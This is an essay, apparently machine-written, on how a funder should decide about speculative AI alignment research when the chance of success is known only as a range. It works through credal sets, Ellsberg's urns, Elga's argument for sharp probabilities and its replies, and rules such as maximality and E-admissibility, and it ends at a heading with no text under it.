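# Funding speculative alignment research when the odds of success are known only as a range

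## The funding problem when the odds of success are only known as a range

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Some of its research programmes, called agendas, are speculative, meaning that they will probably fail but would be very valuable if they worked. A funder considering one usually also has a safe option, which is another use of the money with a smaller and roughly predictable benefit.

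The standard method in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. For a speculative agenda, the funder may not have a single probability to use. A new line of theory has no record of earlier trials and its reviewers may disagree, so the funder may be able to justify only a range for the chance of success, such as 0.1 to 10 percent. The standard method can favour the safe option at 0.1 percent and the agenda at 10 percent.

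Charities face the same difficulty. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, compares a food bank, which will almost certainly reduce hunger, with an experimental start-up whose odds of reducing poverty are hard to determine. She also compares programmes such as malaria nets with campaigns against nuclear weapons or for pandemic precautions, each of which lowers the chance of an enormous loss by a small and uncertain amount. She calls these campaigns "existential insurance". Buchak does not discuss alignment research, but an agenda meant to prevent an AI catastrophe fits her description.

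### Credence, expected value and the credal set

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.03 that an agenda will succeed thinks success about as likely as drawing one of three marked tickets from a hundred. The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If success is worth V units, failure is worth nothing and the credence in success is p, then

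expected value of the agenda = p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V.

With V at 1,000 and p at 0.03, the expected value is 30 units. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, tells a person to choose the option for which this sum is highest. ("Utility" is the theory's word for the value of an outcome.)

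The theory assumes that there is a single p. Critics have long doubted that evidence always justifies one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a forecast that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, where it is hard to say why someone's credence should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497. A single number can also be the same whether a great deal of evidence lies behind it or none. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis illustrate this in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* with an oddly shaped object that can land on side A or side B. A person who knows nothing about how it falls might reasonably have a credence of 50 percent in A. If a trustworthy friend then reports having thrown it in 500 earlier games, with half of them ending on A, the person knows far more, but the credence is still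 50 percent.

One response is to describe a person's opinion with a set of probabilities. This credal set, which philosophers also call a representor, contains every probability assignment that the person's evidence leaves open. Before the friend's report, the credal set for the odd object might include every probability of A from 0 to 1. Afterwards it shrinks towards 50 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the committee as a whole represents what the person believes. Each member can calculate an option's expected value, so the option has a set of expected values, one for each member.

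A credal set, which is a set of complete probability assignments, can hold more information than a list of ranges. Suppose two agendas rest on opposing hypotheses about how advanced AI systems will learn, and each has either a 1 percent or a 5 percent chance of success. The funder may also know that whenever one has the high chance, the other has the low one. Two separate ranges leave out that connection, which a credal set can include. For a single agenda that either succeeds or fails, the distinction makes no difference, because the range for success fixes the range for failure.

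### Risk and ambiguity

Economists use risk to mean uncertainty in which the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and ambiguity to mean uncertainty about which probabilities are right. The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known illustration of the distinction in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He described two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. The ratio in Urn I is unknown, while Urn II contains exactly 50 of each.

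The person first chooses an urn to draw a ball from, and wins $100 if the ball is red. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred Urn II. The person then chooses again, this time winning $100 if the ball is black, and most people again preferred Urn II. Both answers seem natural, but no single credence fits the two together. Let r be the person's credence that a ball from Urn I is red. Preferring Urn II for red implies that r is below one half, but preferring it for black implies that 1 − r is below one half, so r is above one half.

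A credal set removes the contradiction. A bet on Urn II has an expected value of $50 whichever colour wins. If the evidence allows any mix of colours in Urn I, a bet on that urn has an expected value anywhere from $0 to $100, again for either colour. Someone who gives extra weight to the lower part of that range will choose Urn II both times. Ellsberg described the behaviour similarly, saying that many people choose as though the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply, even though they don't actually expect the worst.

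This is ambiguity aversion, the preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones, other things equal. Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to respondents who included several prominent decision theorists, and not all of them showed it. A minority deliberately chose the unknown urn, and some respondents' answers fit expected utility theory. Many experiments have since found ambiguity aversion, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites work suggesting that it is rarer than researchers usually suppose. How common the preference is does not settle whether it is reasonable.

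A speculative agenda involves both risk and ambiguity. If the funder learned that the chance of success was exactly 3 percent, the ambiguity would be gone, but the agenda would still have a 97 percent chance of failing. A funder who objects that the project will probably fail is objecting to risk, while one who objects that nobody knows how likely it is to fail is objecting to ambiguity. Buchak treats attitudes to the two as independent, so a person may dislike one without disliking the other. Expected value is neutral about risk, so a 1 percent chance of 1,000 units counts the same as 10 units for certain.

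### The standard example

In a simple example, the safe option and the agenda cost the same. The safe option is worth 10 units, while the agenda is worth 1,000 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The funder's credal set includes every chance of success from 0.1 to 10 percent, and the evidence favours no part of that range over another.

The agenda's expected value ranges from 1 unit (0.001 × 1,000) on the most pessimistic estimate to 100 units (0.1 × 1,000) on the most optimistic. The safe option's is 10 units under every probability in the set, so the agenda is between a tenth and ten times as good as the safe option.

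Between these estimates lies the break-even probability, the chance of success at which the two options have equal expected value. It is the value of the safe option divided by the value of success:

break-even probability = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 percent.

The agenda has a higher expected value than the safe option only if its chance of success is above 1 percent. The funder therefore doesn't need to know the exact chance, only whether it is above or below 1 percent, but the range extends far to both sides of that threshold, from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

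The units are illustrative. They could be lives saved or any other measure of good on which twice as many units are twice as good. Nobody has measured the value of a successful alignment agenda on such a scale. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio between the prize and the safe option, so 50 units against 5,000 would be the same problem. Buchak also uses small round numbers, and warns that in real cases the values may be much larger and the probabilities much smaller.

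She compares a sure gain of about 1 unit with a programme that reduces the probability of a 100-unit loss by roughly one percentage point, give or take some margin. At the middle of her range, the programme is therefore always worth the same as the sure gain, which isolates the effect of a person's attitude to ambiguity. A funder of research has no reason to expect the two to be equal. In the standard example, by contrast, the break-even point is close to the bottom of the range in percentage points, so most of the range lies above it.

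This calculation treats failed research as worth nothing and the safe option's value as known. In practice, failed research is rarely worth exactly nothing, because it may train people or rule out an approach. If failure produced 2 units of benefit, the break-even probability would fall to 8 ÷ 998, or about 0.8 percent. Failure that did harm would raise it. The safe option's value is also uncertain. Buchak cites estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents one additional death for every $2,676 to $7,458. The upper figure is almost three times the lower, a wide margin for a programme that serves as a model of reliability. But treating the safe option's value as fixed introduces little error, because this margin is small beside the hundredfold range in the agenda's chance of success.

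### When the range matters

A wide range of probabilities does not always make the choice hard. In this example, the safe option stays at 10 units and the range stays at 0.1 to 10 percent, while the value of success varies.

| Value of success | Expected value at 0.1 percent | Expected value at 10 percent | Compared with a sure 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 0.05 | 5 | Lower throughout the range |
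| 1,000 units | 1 | 100 | Lower at one end, higher at the other |
| 20,000 units | 20 | 2,000 | Higher throughout the range |

If success is worth less than 100 units, even a 10 percent chance of it is worth less than 10 units, so the safe option is better under every probability in the credal set. If success is worth more than 10,000 units, even a 0.1 percent chance of it is worth more than 10 units, so the agenda is better under every probability. In the committee picture, the vote is unanimous in both cases. Under all the main rules for choosing with credal sets, a unanimous vote settles the decision, so the funder should reject the agenda in the first case and fund it in the second, even though the odds are still known only as a range.

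The rules can disagree only when success is worth between 100 and 10,000 units, where some members of the committee favour the agenda and others the safe option. At each border, one end of the range makes the two options tie, so dividing the value of the safe option by each end gives the borders: 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 and 10 ÷ 0.001 = 10,000. Because the upper end of the range is a hundred times the lower, the upper border is also a hundred times the lower one. Narrowing the range to between 0.5 and 2 percent would shrink the disputed zone to values between 500 and 2,000 units, which still includes the standard example. A range of 2 to 10 percent is wider in percentage points than 0.5 to 2 percent, but it would take the standard example out of dispute because all of it lies above 1 percent, the chance of success at which the two options tie in that example.

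Some disputes about speculative research therefore need no theory of ambiguity. Two people who agree on the range of odds may disagree about funding only because one values success at 50,000 units and the other at 50, and a decision rule will not resolve that. But the upper border exists only if the lower end of the range is above zero. If the credal set also included a zero chance of success, the agenda's lowest expected value would be zero whatever the prize, and no prize could make funding it the better choice at every probability in the set.

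### Four families of answer

Inside the disputed zone, the funder needs a rule for combining the committee's conflicting verdicts. The rules described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility all reduce to maximising expected value when the credal set contains only one probability assignment, but they differ when it contains several. None of them has become standard. Radzvilas and colleagues, who ran simulated betting contests between decision methods, found no rule for credal sets as popular as expected value is for single credences, so they programmed nine approaches.

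The main proposals fall into four families:

- The funder can settle on one probability within the range and maximise expected value in the usual way.
- Under maximality and E-admissibility, the funder uses the credal set to separate permitted options from forbidden ones, and may choose any option that is permitted.
- Under Γ-maximin (the first symbol is the Greek capital gamma), the funder compares the options by their lowest expected values across the credal set.
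- The funder can also take account of both the best and the worst case, either by averaging each option's highest and lowest expected values or by comparing how far each choice might fall short of the best one available.

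## The case for settling on one probability

Precise Bayesians hold that a rational person has a single credence, or degree of belief, for every claim. They would advise the funder to average the chances of success in the range, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, and then to use that average to maximise expected value.

A funder can average the range because, for a single grant, the spread around the average makes no difference to expected value. Suppose the funder thinks it equally likely that the agenda's chance of success is 0.5 percent or 4 percent. In the standard example, where success is worth 1,000 units, the agenda is worth 5 units in the first case and 40 in the second, so its expected value is 22.5 units. It would be the same if the chance were known to be 2.25 percent, the average of the two.

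Precise Bayesians add that the funder cannot avoid the question, because turning the agenda down is also a decision. Someone who cares only about expected value has a reason to turn it down only if the chance of success is below the break-even probability of 1 percent. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) argues similarly that, in foreign policy, nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing success is likely enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs.

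A funder can settle on one probability and still show how little they know, by recording separately how much new evidence should change it. A probability based on little evidence should change much more when new evidence arrives than the same probability based on a great deal.

### Elga's two bets

These considerations make a single number convenient, but the philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a rational person must have one, because there is no acceptable account of how someone with a range of probabilities should act. He grants that ranges have some appeal, and gives an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, most people would find any exact figure absurd, and a range such as 10 to 80 percent seems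 more honest.

His argument uses two bets on some claim H, for example that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

Someone offers the person Bet A, then offers Bet B immediately after the person accepts or refuses Bet A. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H in between, cares only about money, and values every dollar equally. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, because one wins $15 and the other loses $10.

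If p is the person's credence in H, the expected values in dollars are:

Bet A: 15 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 15 − 25p

Bet B: 15 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking on its own if p is below 60 percent, and Bet B if p is above 40 percent. Every possible credence meets at least one of these conditions, so a precise Bayesian never refuses both. Accepting only one can be reasonable, because someone who is 90 percent confident in H expects to gain $12.50 from Bet B alone, compared with a certain $5 from taking both.

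Suppose the person's credal set for H runs from 10 to 80 percent. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Since each bet is better than nothing under some probabilities and worse under others, many rules for credal sets allow the person to accept or refuse either one. But a person who refuses both gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would do this.

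A defender of ranges could avoid the problem with a stricter rule, such as always betting according to the midpoint of the range. The midpoint of 10 to 80 percent is 45 percent, so a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too thin to support a credence of exactly 45 percent is also too thin to support a price of exactly $45.

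### Replies to Elga

Some defenders of credal sets accept that a person may refuse both bets. Elga reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi said the same of a similar case, holding that nobody has to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this view, and only asks readers to picture someone refusing both bets. The view is still hard to accept, because the person foresaw both offers and could have ended up $5 richer by taking both, whether or not it rained.

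Another reply is that acting narrows the range, so a person who refuses Bet A comes to have a range of 60 to 80 percent for H and therefore accepts Bet B. Elga's objection to this seems decisive. Someone unsure about rain may reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. If acting narrowed the range, putting on the poncho would make the person confident of rain, although the choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

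A more promising reply is to assess whole plans. Refusing both bets yields nothing and accepting both yields $5, so refusing both is worse than accepting both under every probability in the credal set. A rational person who refuses Bet A would therefore plan to accept Bet B, and would keep to that plan. In a variant of this reply, each refusal is permissible on its own, but refusing both bets in sequence is irrational.

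Elga objects to both versions with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she is offered Bet B after refusing Bet A. In the other, she is offered only Bet B. Her beliefs about the rain are the same in both situations, and so are the consequences of accepting or refusing Bet B. Elga concludes that she cannot be rationally required to accept Bet B in one situation and free to refuse it in the other. If breaking a plan doesn't lose Sally any money, he sees no reason for her not to break it.

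Elga acknowledges that some theorists disagree. Defenders of resolute choice hold that a rational person sometimes has to follow an earlier plan, because people who keep their plans do better at getting what they want. This reply is stronger for a real funder than for Sally in Elga's example. A foundation that announces a programme gives its staff and grantees reasons to rely on it, so abandoning the plan has a drawback that the example leaves out.

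One rule for credal sets can handle these bets without binding plans. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of maximising minimum expected utility, which is Γ-maximin, against Elga's objection. If the person looks ahead, the arithmetic favours them:

- After accepting Bet A, the person has a prospect with a lowest expected value of −$5. Adding Bet B turns it into a certain $5, so the person accepts.
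- After refusing Bet A, the person compares nothing with Bet B, which has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, and so refuses.

A person who foresees this is choosing between $5 and nothing when offered Bet A, and will take both bets. Under Γ-maximin, only someone who considers each bet separately and ignores what comes next makes the mistake of refusing both. Foresight is not enough under maximality, because someone who refuses Bet A may still take or refuse Bet B, so defending maximality requires the reply about plans.

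Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if having an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness, like the vagueness of the word "tall". One way to develop the idea is to treat each probability in the credal set as an acceptable way of making the person's opinion exact. Refusing both bets is a mistake under every probability in the set, so it is clearly a mistake, even though it remains unclear which bet the person should take. This gives the right verdict on the pair of bets, but it helps less with a single grant, where some probabilities in the set favour the agenda and others favour the safe option.

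Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, conclude that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. That seems right, at least for these two bets. Elga has shown that a person with a range of probabilities must look beyond the decision at hand, but not that nobody may have a range.

In July 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum shared Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* under the same title and used it to dismiss an argument that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to another. If some of the replies to the paper succeed, it cannot support that dismissal by itself.

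Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which probability the funder should use. He says explicitly that the same evidence may permit several precise credences. One funder could have a credence of 0.5 percent in the agenda's success and reject it, while another had a credence of 4 percent and funded it, and both would be consistent with his argument. The argument also relies on a pair of bets, and a single grant has no matching second bet. The closest equivalent is a portfolio of two agendas that succeed under opposite hypotheses.

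### Ambiguity aversion over time

Looking ahead lets someone using Γ-maximin handle Elga's bets, but it creates other problems. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's urn choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to sunk costs (money already spent that cannot be recovered).

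*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier draft, sets out the example. An urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Before a ball is drawn, a person may pay a fee to receive $10 if it is yellow. The person then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, bets on black or red, winning $10 if correct.

A person following Γ-maximin compares complete plans by their lowest expected values:

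| Plan | Lowest expected value before the fee | With a $3 fee | With a $4 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing, then bet on black | $3.33 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Pay nothing, then bet on red | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay the fee, then bet on black | $3.33 | $0.33 | −$0.67 |
| Pay the fee, then bet on red | $6.67 | $3.67 | $2.67 |

Paying the fee and betting on red has a known chance of winning, because exactly 80 of the 120 balls are red or yellow. The best plan is to pay and then bet on red if the fee is $3, but to pay nothing and bet on black if it is $4. Yet once the person knows that the ball is not yellow, the remaining choice involves the same evidence and prizes in both cases, and only the money already spent differs.

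The person could instead reconsider after learning that the ball is not yellow. Updating every probability in the set gives black a chance of at least one third, while red's chance could be zero, so black is now the better bet under Γ-maximin. Someone who paid in order to bet on red would then abandon the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein construct a version in which such a person pays a small sum and ends up with a prospect that was available for free. If the person foresees the change of mind, the remaining way to prevent it may be to refuse free information. The same problem arises with pilot grants.

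In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to the published article, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi argues that the seemingly unreasonable results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. This fairly describes the urn case, where the person cannot keep the Ellsberg preferences, follow the original plan and ignore past spending all at once. But a precise Bayesian gives up only the Ellsberg preferences and can still do the other two. Whether that is a loss depends on whether those preferences were reasonable.

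Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who avoid unknown odds are applying a useful habit in the wrong place. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, or can influence the odds. Avoiding unknown odds is sensible then, but it serves no purpose when the bet is on a draw from an urn that nobody can manipulate. Research funding is more like ordinary life than like the urn, since applicants usually know more than the funder about the weaknesses of their agenda. A funder who suspects this can lower the estimated chance of success without adopting any special attitude to ambiguity.

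Among the funder's alternatives to a single probability, their criticism applies mainly to Γ-maximin and other rules that build in a dislike of ambiguity. They set aside minimax regret and theories that allow a person to have no preference either way between two options, which is the approach behind maximality.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

Precise Bayesians can also point to evidence about prediction. If numerical estimates of complex events were no better than vague ones, making them less exact should barely reduce their accuracy. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

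The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into a few bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much the score worsened. To avoid treating related forecasts as independent, they compared average scores on the 380 questions.

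| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss of accuracy, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 equal bins | 1.9 percent | 40.4 percent |
| 3 equal bins | 11.8 percent | 236.1 percent |
| 2 equal bins | 31.4 percent | 562.0 percent |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers in each year. A few questions with very low original scores inflate their average losses, but their median losses were still 10.2, 54.7 and 141.7 percent. Skill, practice and an hour of training in probability predicted who benefited from precision, while education and numeracy did not. These results make it hard to dismiss numerical judgement about politics as false precision.

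These results provide much weaker support for exact odds on a speculative agenda. The range of 0.1 to 10 percent falls within the lowest of the seven bins, which covers forecasts from 0 to 14 percent. In that bin, rounding worsened the whole group's average Brier score by 3.4 percent but improved the median by 0.5 percent. When Friedman and colleagues used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median for the whole group. Superforecasters still did better with their original numbers. Rounding worsened their Brier scores by 85.8 percent on average and 32.2 percent at the median.

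The Brier score is also insensitive to the differences that matter to the funder. Forecasting 0.5 percent for an event with a true chance of 2 percent adds only 0.000225 to the expected score, while the average score in the study was 0.153. In the standard example, the same error would lead the funder to reject an agenda worth 20 units in favour of a safe option worth 10.

The forecasters also had far better conditions for learning than a research funder has. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and a judge could check every outcome. An alignment agenda may take many years to succeed or fail, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded. The study compared exact numbers with rounded versions of the same numbers. It did not compare people who gave single probabilities with people who gave ranges and used a decision rule for them, so it supports careful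 numerical estimates more directly than it supports precise Bayesianism.

### Which number?

A funder persuaded to use a single probability still has to choose one. In the standard example, the evidence favours no part of the range over another, but the funder could still average the range in several ways.

The arithmetic midpoint is (0.1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.05 percent, which gives the agenda an expected value of 50.5 units. This midpoint is the average if equal distances in percentage points deserve equal weight. A funder who weights the range this way is about 91 percent confident that the chance of success is above the break-even point.

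But the funder may think in multiples instead, so that the step from 0.1 to 1 percent is as large as the step from 1 to 10 percent. A spread that gives equal weight to equal multiples is called log-uniform. Its mean is the difference between the ends divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio:

(10 − 0.1) ÷ ln(100) = 9.9 ÷ 4.605 = about 2.15 percent.

The agenda is then worth about 21.5 units, so the funder should still choose it, although the chance of success is now as likely to be below 1 percent as above it.

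The geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the two ends, is 1 percent. At that probability the agenda is worth 10 units and the funder is indifferent. This midpoint is the median of the log-uniform spread, but expected value depends on the mean, so a precise Bayesian who adopts that spread should use its mean, 2.15 percent. A funder might still reach 1 percent when combining the opinions of two reviewers, one at each end of the range, because people sometimes average such estimates by taking their geometric mean.

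These methods become more sensitive if the lower end of the range moves. In this table, the upper end stays at 10 percent and the break-even point stays at 1 percent.

| Lower end | Arithmetic midpoint | Mean of log-uniform spread | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 5.05 percent: fund | 2.15 percent: fund | 1 percent: indifferent |
| 0.01 percent | 5.01 percent: fund | 1.45 percent: fund | 0.32 percent: reject |
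| 0.0001 percent | 5.00 percent: fund | 0.87 percent: reject | 0.03 percent: reject |

As the lower end of the range approaches zero, the arithmetic midpoint hardly changes, but the other two fall. The decision may therefore depend on whether the most pessimistic credible estimate is one in a thousand or one in a million, which is hard to judge for a new line of research. It also depends on the value of success. If success were worth 300 units, the agenda's expected value would be about 15 units using the arithmetic midpoint, which is above the safe option, but about 6.5 using the log-uniform mean, which is below it.

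Taking the midpoint of each range separately can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three hypotheses is true, and three reviewers each give a different hypothesis 60 percent and the other two 20 percent. Each hypothesis then has a range of 20 to 60 percent and a midpoint of 40 percent, so the midpoints add up to 120 percent. Someone who used them as prices would pay $1.20 for three bets, one on each hypothesis, that together return exactly $1. Averaging the reviewers' probabilities avoids this, because it gives each hypothesis one third.

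The main objection to always having a best guess rests on the choice of average. The philosophers whom Elga opposes, including Levi and James Joyce, hold that thin evidence calls for an indefinite opinion, however capable the person weighing it. Greater intelligence or a faster computer would not reveal whether 5.05 or 2.15 percent was correct. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply to Elga, lists agnosticism among the things that theories with single credences have serious difficulty treating. Under such a theory, a funder who has suspended judgement about whether the chance is above 1 percent must still report a figure that answers the question.

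Precise Bayesians can answer that the ends of a range are arbitrary too. If nothing justifies 2.15 percent over 2.2, nothing justifies a lower end of 0.1 percent over 0.08. Elga mentions the suggestion that a range should have vague boundaries, which would remove the false exactness but make the range harder to use. In the standard example, however, small changes to the ends matter less than the choice of average. The range includes the break-even point of 1 percent whether its lower end is 0.1, 0.08 or 0.0001 percent, but the log-uniform mean drops below that point as the lower end moves from 0.08 to 0.0001 percent.

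The funder can also treat the range as uncertainty about which probability the evidence supports, assign a weight to each candidate probability, and take the weighted average. This explains how someone can hesitate between 1 and 5 percent and still accept that they should use a single probability. But the funder then needs a reason for the weights, and must again choose between giving equal weight to equal differences in percentage points and giving equal weight to equal multiples.

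The remaining argument for a single probability is that the funder has to act. The money will go to one option or the other, but a person can choose without judging one option better, as people do when two routes home seem equally good. Funding the agenda shows at most that the funder was willing to act as though its chance of success was at least 1 percent. It does not show that the funder had an exact credence or that the evidence supported one.

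A funder with many applications can choose in advance how to average each range into a single probability, and use that method for every agenda. This keeps staff from changing the method to suit a favourite proposal. The funder can also publish the estimate so that others can challenge it. These are good reasons for an organisation to adopt a single number as policy, even if its staff do not think the number truly represents what they believe.

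## Maximality and E-admissibility: funding is allowed but not required

A funder who does not want to reduce the range to a single probability can use the whole range to rule options out, by applying interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility. Each of these rules forbids some options and leaves the funder free to choose among the rest, but they have different criteria for forbidding an option.

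### Definitions and origins

Let X be one of the funder's options. For a given credal set:

- Interval dominance forbids X if the lowest expected value of some other option is above the highest expected value of X.
- Maximality forbids X if some single other option has a higher expected value than X at every probability in the set.
- E-admissibility forbids X unless there is at least one probability in the set at which no other option has a higher expected value than X.

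Maximality requires X to do at least as well as each rival at some probability in the range, and that probability can differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single probability at which X does at least as well as all of them.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished a maximal option, which no alternative beats, from an optimal one, which is at least as good as every alternative. The statistician Peter Walley applied maximality to sets of probabilities in a 1991 book. On his account, a person prefers Y to X if they would pay to exchange X for Y. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, credits E-admissibility to the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi.

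Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is also maximal and that every maximal option passes interval dominance, so interval dominance is the most lenient of the three. He suggests using it as a first screen because it needs only the highest and lowest expected value of each option. A funder with 100 applications would need 200 figures, while maximality involves 9,900 comparisons between one application and another. He also shows that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options.

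The standard example has two options, and the range extends to both sides of the break-even probability of 1 percent. Each option is therefore better at some probabilities in the range, so all three rules permit the funder either to fund the agenda or to decline.

### A half-sized grant

The rules can give different verdicts when the funder has more options. Suppose the funder can split the money equally between the agenda and the safe option, and that half the money buys half the chance of success. The split would be worth 500p + 5 units, where p is the chance of success with full funding, or 500p + 4 if running two grants instead of one uses up 1 unit.

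Two more options help show how the rules differ. A less capable team could do the same research with nine tenths of the first team's chance of success, and a second charity could produce 8 units for certain.

| Option | Expected value | Range | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 1,000p | 1 to 100 | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Safe option | 10 | 10 | Permits | Permits | Permits |
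| Half-sized grant | 500p + 4 | 4.5 to 54 | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Less capable team | 900p | 0.9 to 90 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Second charity | 8 | 8 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

Interval dominance is too lenient because it does not rule out funding the less capable team, even though funding the better team is worth more at every probability of success. It compares the less capable team's best case, 90 units, with the better team's worst case, 1 unit, but these two outcomes cannot occur at the same probability.

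Maximality permits the half-sized grant, but E-admissibility rules it out. The grant is worth more than the agenda when p is below 0.8 percent and more than the safe option when p is above 1.2 percent, so neither alternative is better throughout the range. But the grant is never the best option. When p is 1 percent or less, it is worth at most 9 units, while the safe option is worth 10. When p is 1 percent or more, the agenda is worth at least 1 unit more than the grant. A funder who makes the half-sized grant therefore knows that at least one alternative has a higher expected value, but not which one.

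Maximality permits the split even when it wastes a lot. The overhead could rise from 1 unit to 4.5, nine tenths of what the safe half of the grant contributes, before the agenda would beat the split at every probability. E-admissibility rules out the split if there is any overhead at all.

E-admissibility can forbid an option that it would permit against each alternative alone. It permits the half-sized grant when the only other option is the agenda, and also when the only other option is the safe one, but forbids the grant when all three are available. Maximality depends only on comparisons between pairs, so comparing every pair of options is enough to determine which ones it permits.

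De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, proves that, given some background conditions, maximality follows from requiring that pairwise comparisons determine every choice. E-admissibility follows from requiring that if some mixture of the alternatives is better than an option, at least one of the alternatives in the mixture must be a reason to reject that option. Both requirements are attractive, but a rule that meets both is equivalent to maximising expected value with a single probability, so a funder who keeps a range has to give up one of them.

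### Mogensen's two charities

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) shows how permissive maximality can be by comparing two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could achieve something as good as preventing the death of a child under five for between $757 and $3,197. If these direct effects were all that mattered, a donor who wanted to do the most good would choose the bed nets.

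Mogensen argues that they are a small part of what matters. His argument has four steps:

- Almost all of the difference in value between two actions comes from their effects over the very long run.
- The evidence about those effects is so thin that a reasonable person should have a set of probabilities for them, and some members of the set will give Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
- Maximality is plausible enough as a rule for such sets that nobody can rule it out.
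- Under maximality, a donor who cares only about doing good need not prefer the malaria charity.

Mogensen supports the claim about thin evidence with research on population. Some studies find that when fewer children die, parents have correspondingly fewer children, while others find that births fall by less than deaths. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since it could strain the environment but might speed up innovation. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and a slight change could outweigh everything else. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as a hundred million lives.

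The second step is the hardest to defend. Mogensen admits he cannot prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and relies on the intuition that our evidence about the distant future is this poor.

He also explains why he prefers maximality to E-admissibility, which he calls the liberal rule. One of his reasons is that E-admissibility rules out the preference for known odds that Ellsberg found, because no single probability supports both choices. This reason seems weak, because each of Ellsberg's choices is between two bets, and the rules agree when there are only two options. A person who makes the choices separately can therefore follow the pattern under either rule. Mogensen's better reason is that E-admissibility lets the ranking of two options change with the other options available, as it does with the half-sized grant. He accepts that maximality allows someone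 to refuse both of Elga's bets and so miss a certain $5, but no other rule he considers seems to him better overall.

Mogensen doesn't claim that maximality is correct. He writes that he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty. In a later discussion below Kruus and Mogensen's *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness* (2024), the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell called the conclusion surely false and took this as a reason to reject such wide ranges. Mogensen replied that he was more inclined to blame maximality, for giving too much influence to the probabilities on which the malaria charity does badly. Chappell proposed weighting the probabilities in the set, which would bring back a single expected value. Another commenter suggested using several sets of weights, so that a person could still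 be imprecise without treating every probability alike.

### What carries over to research grants

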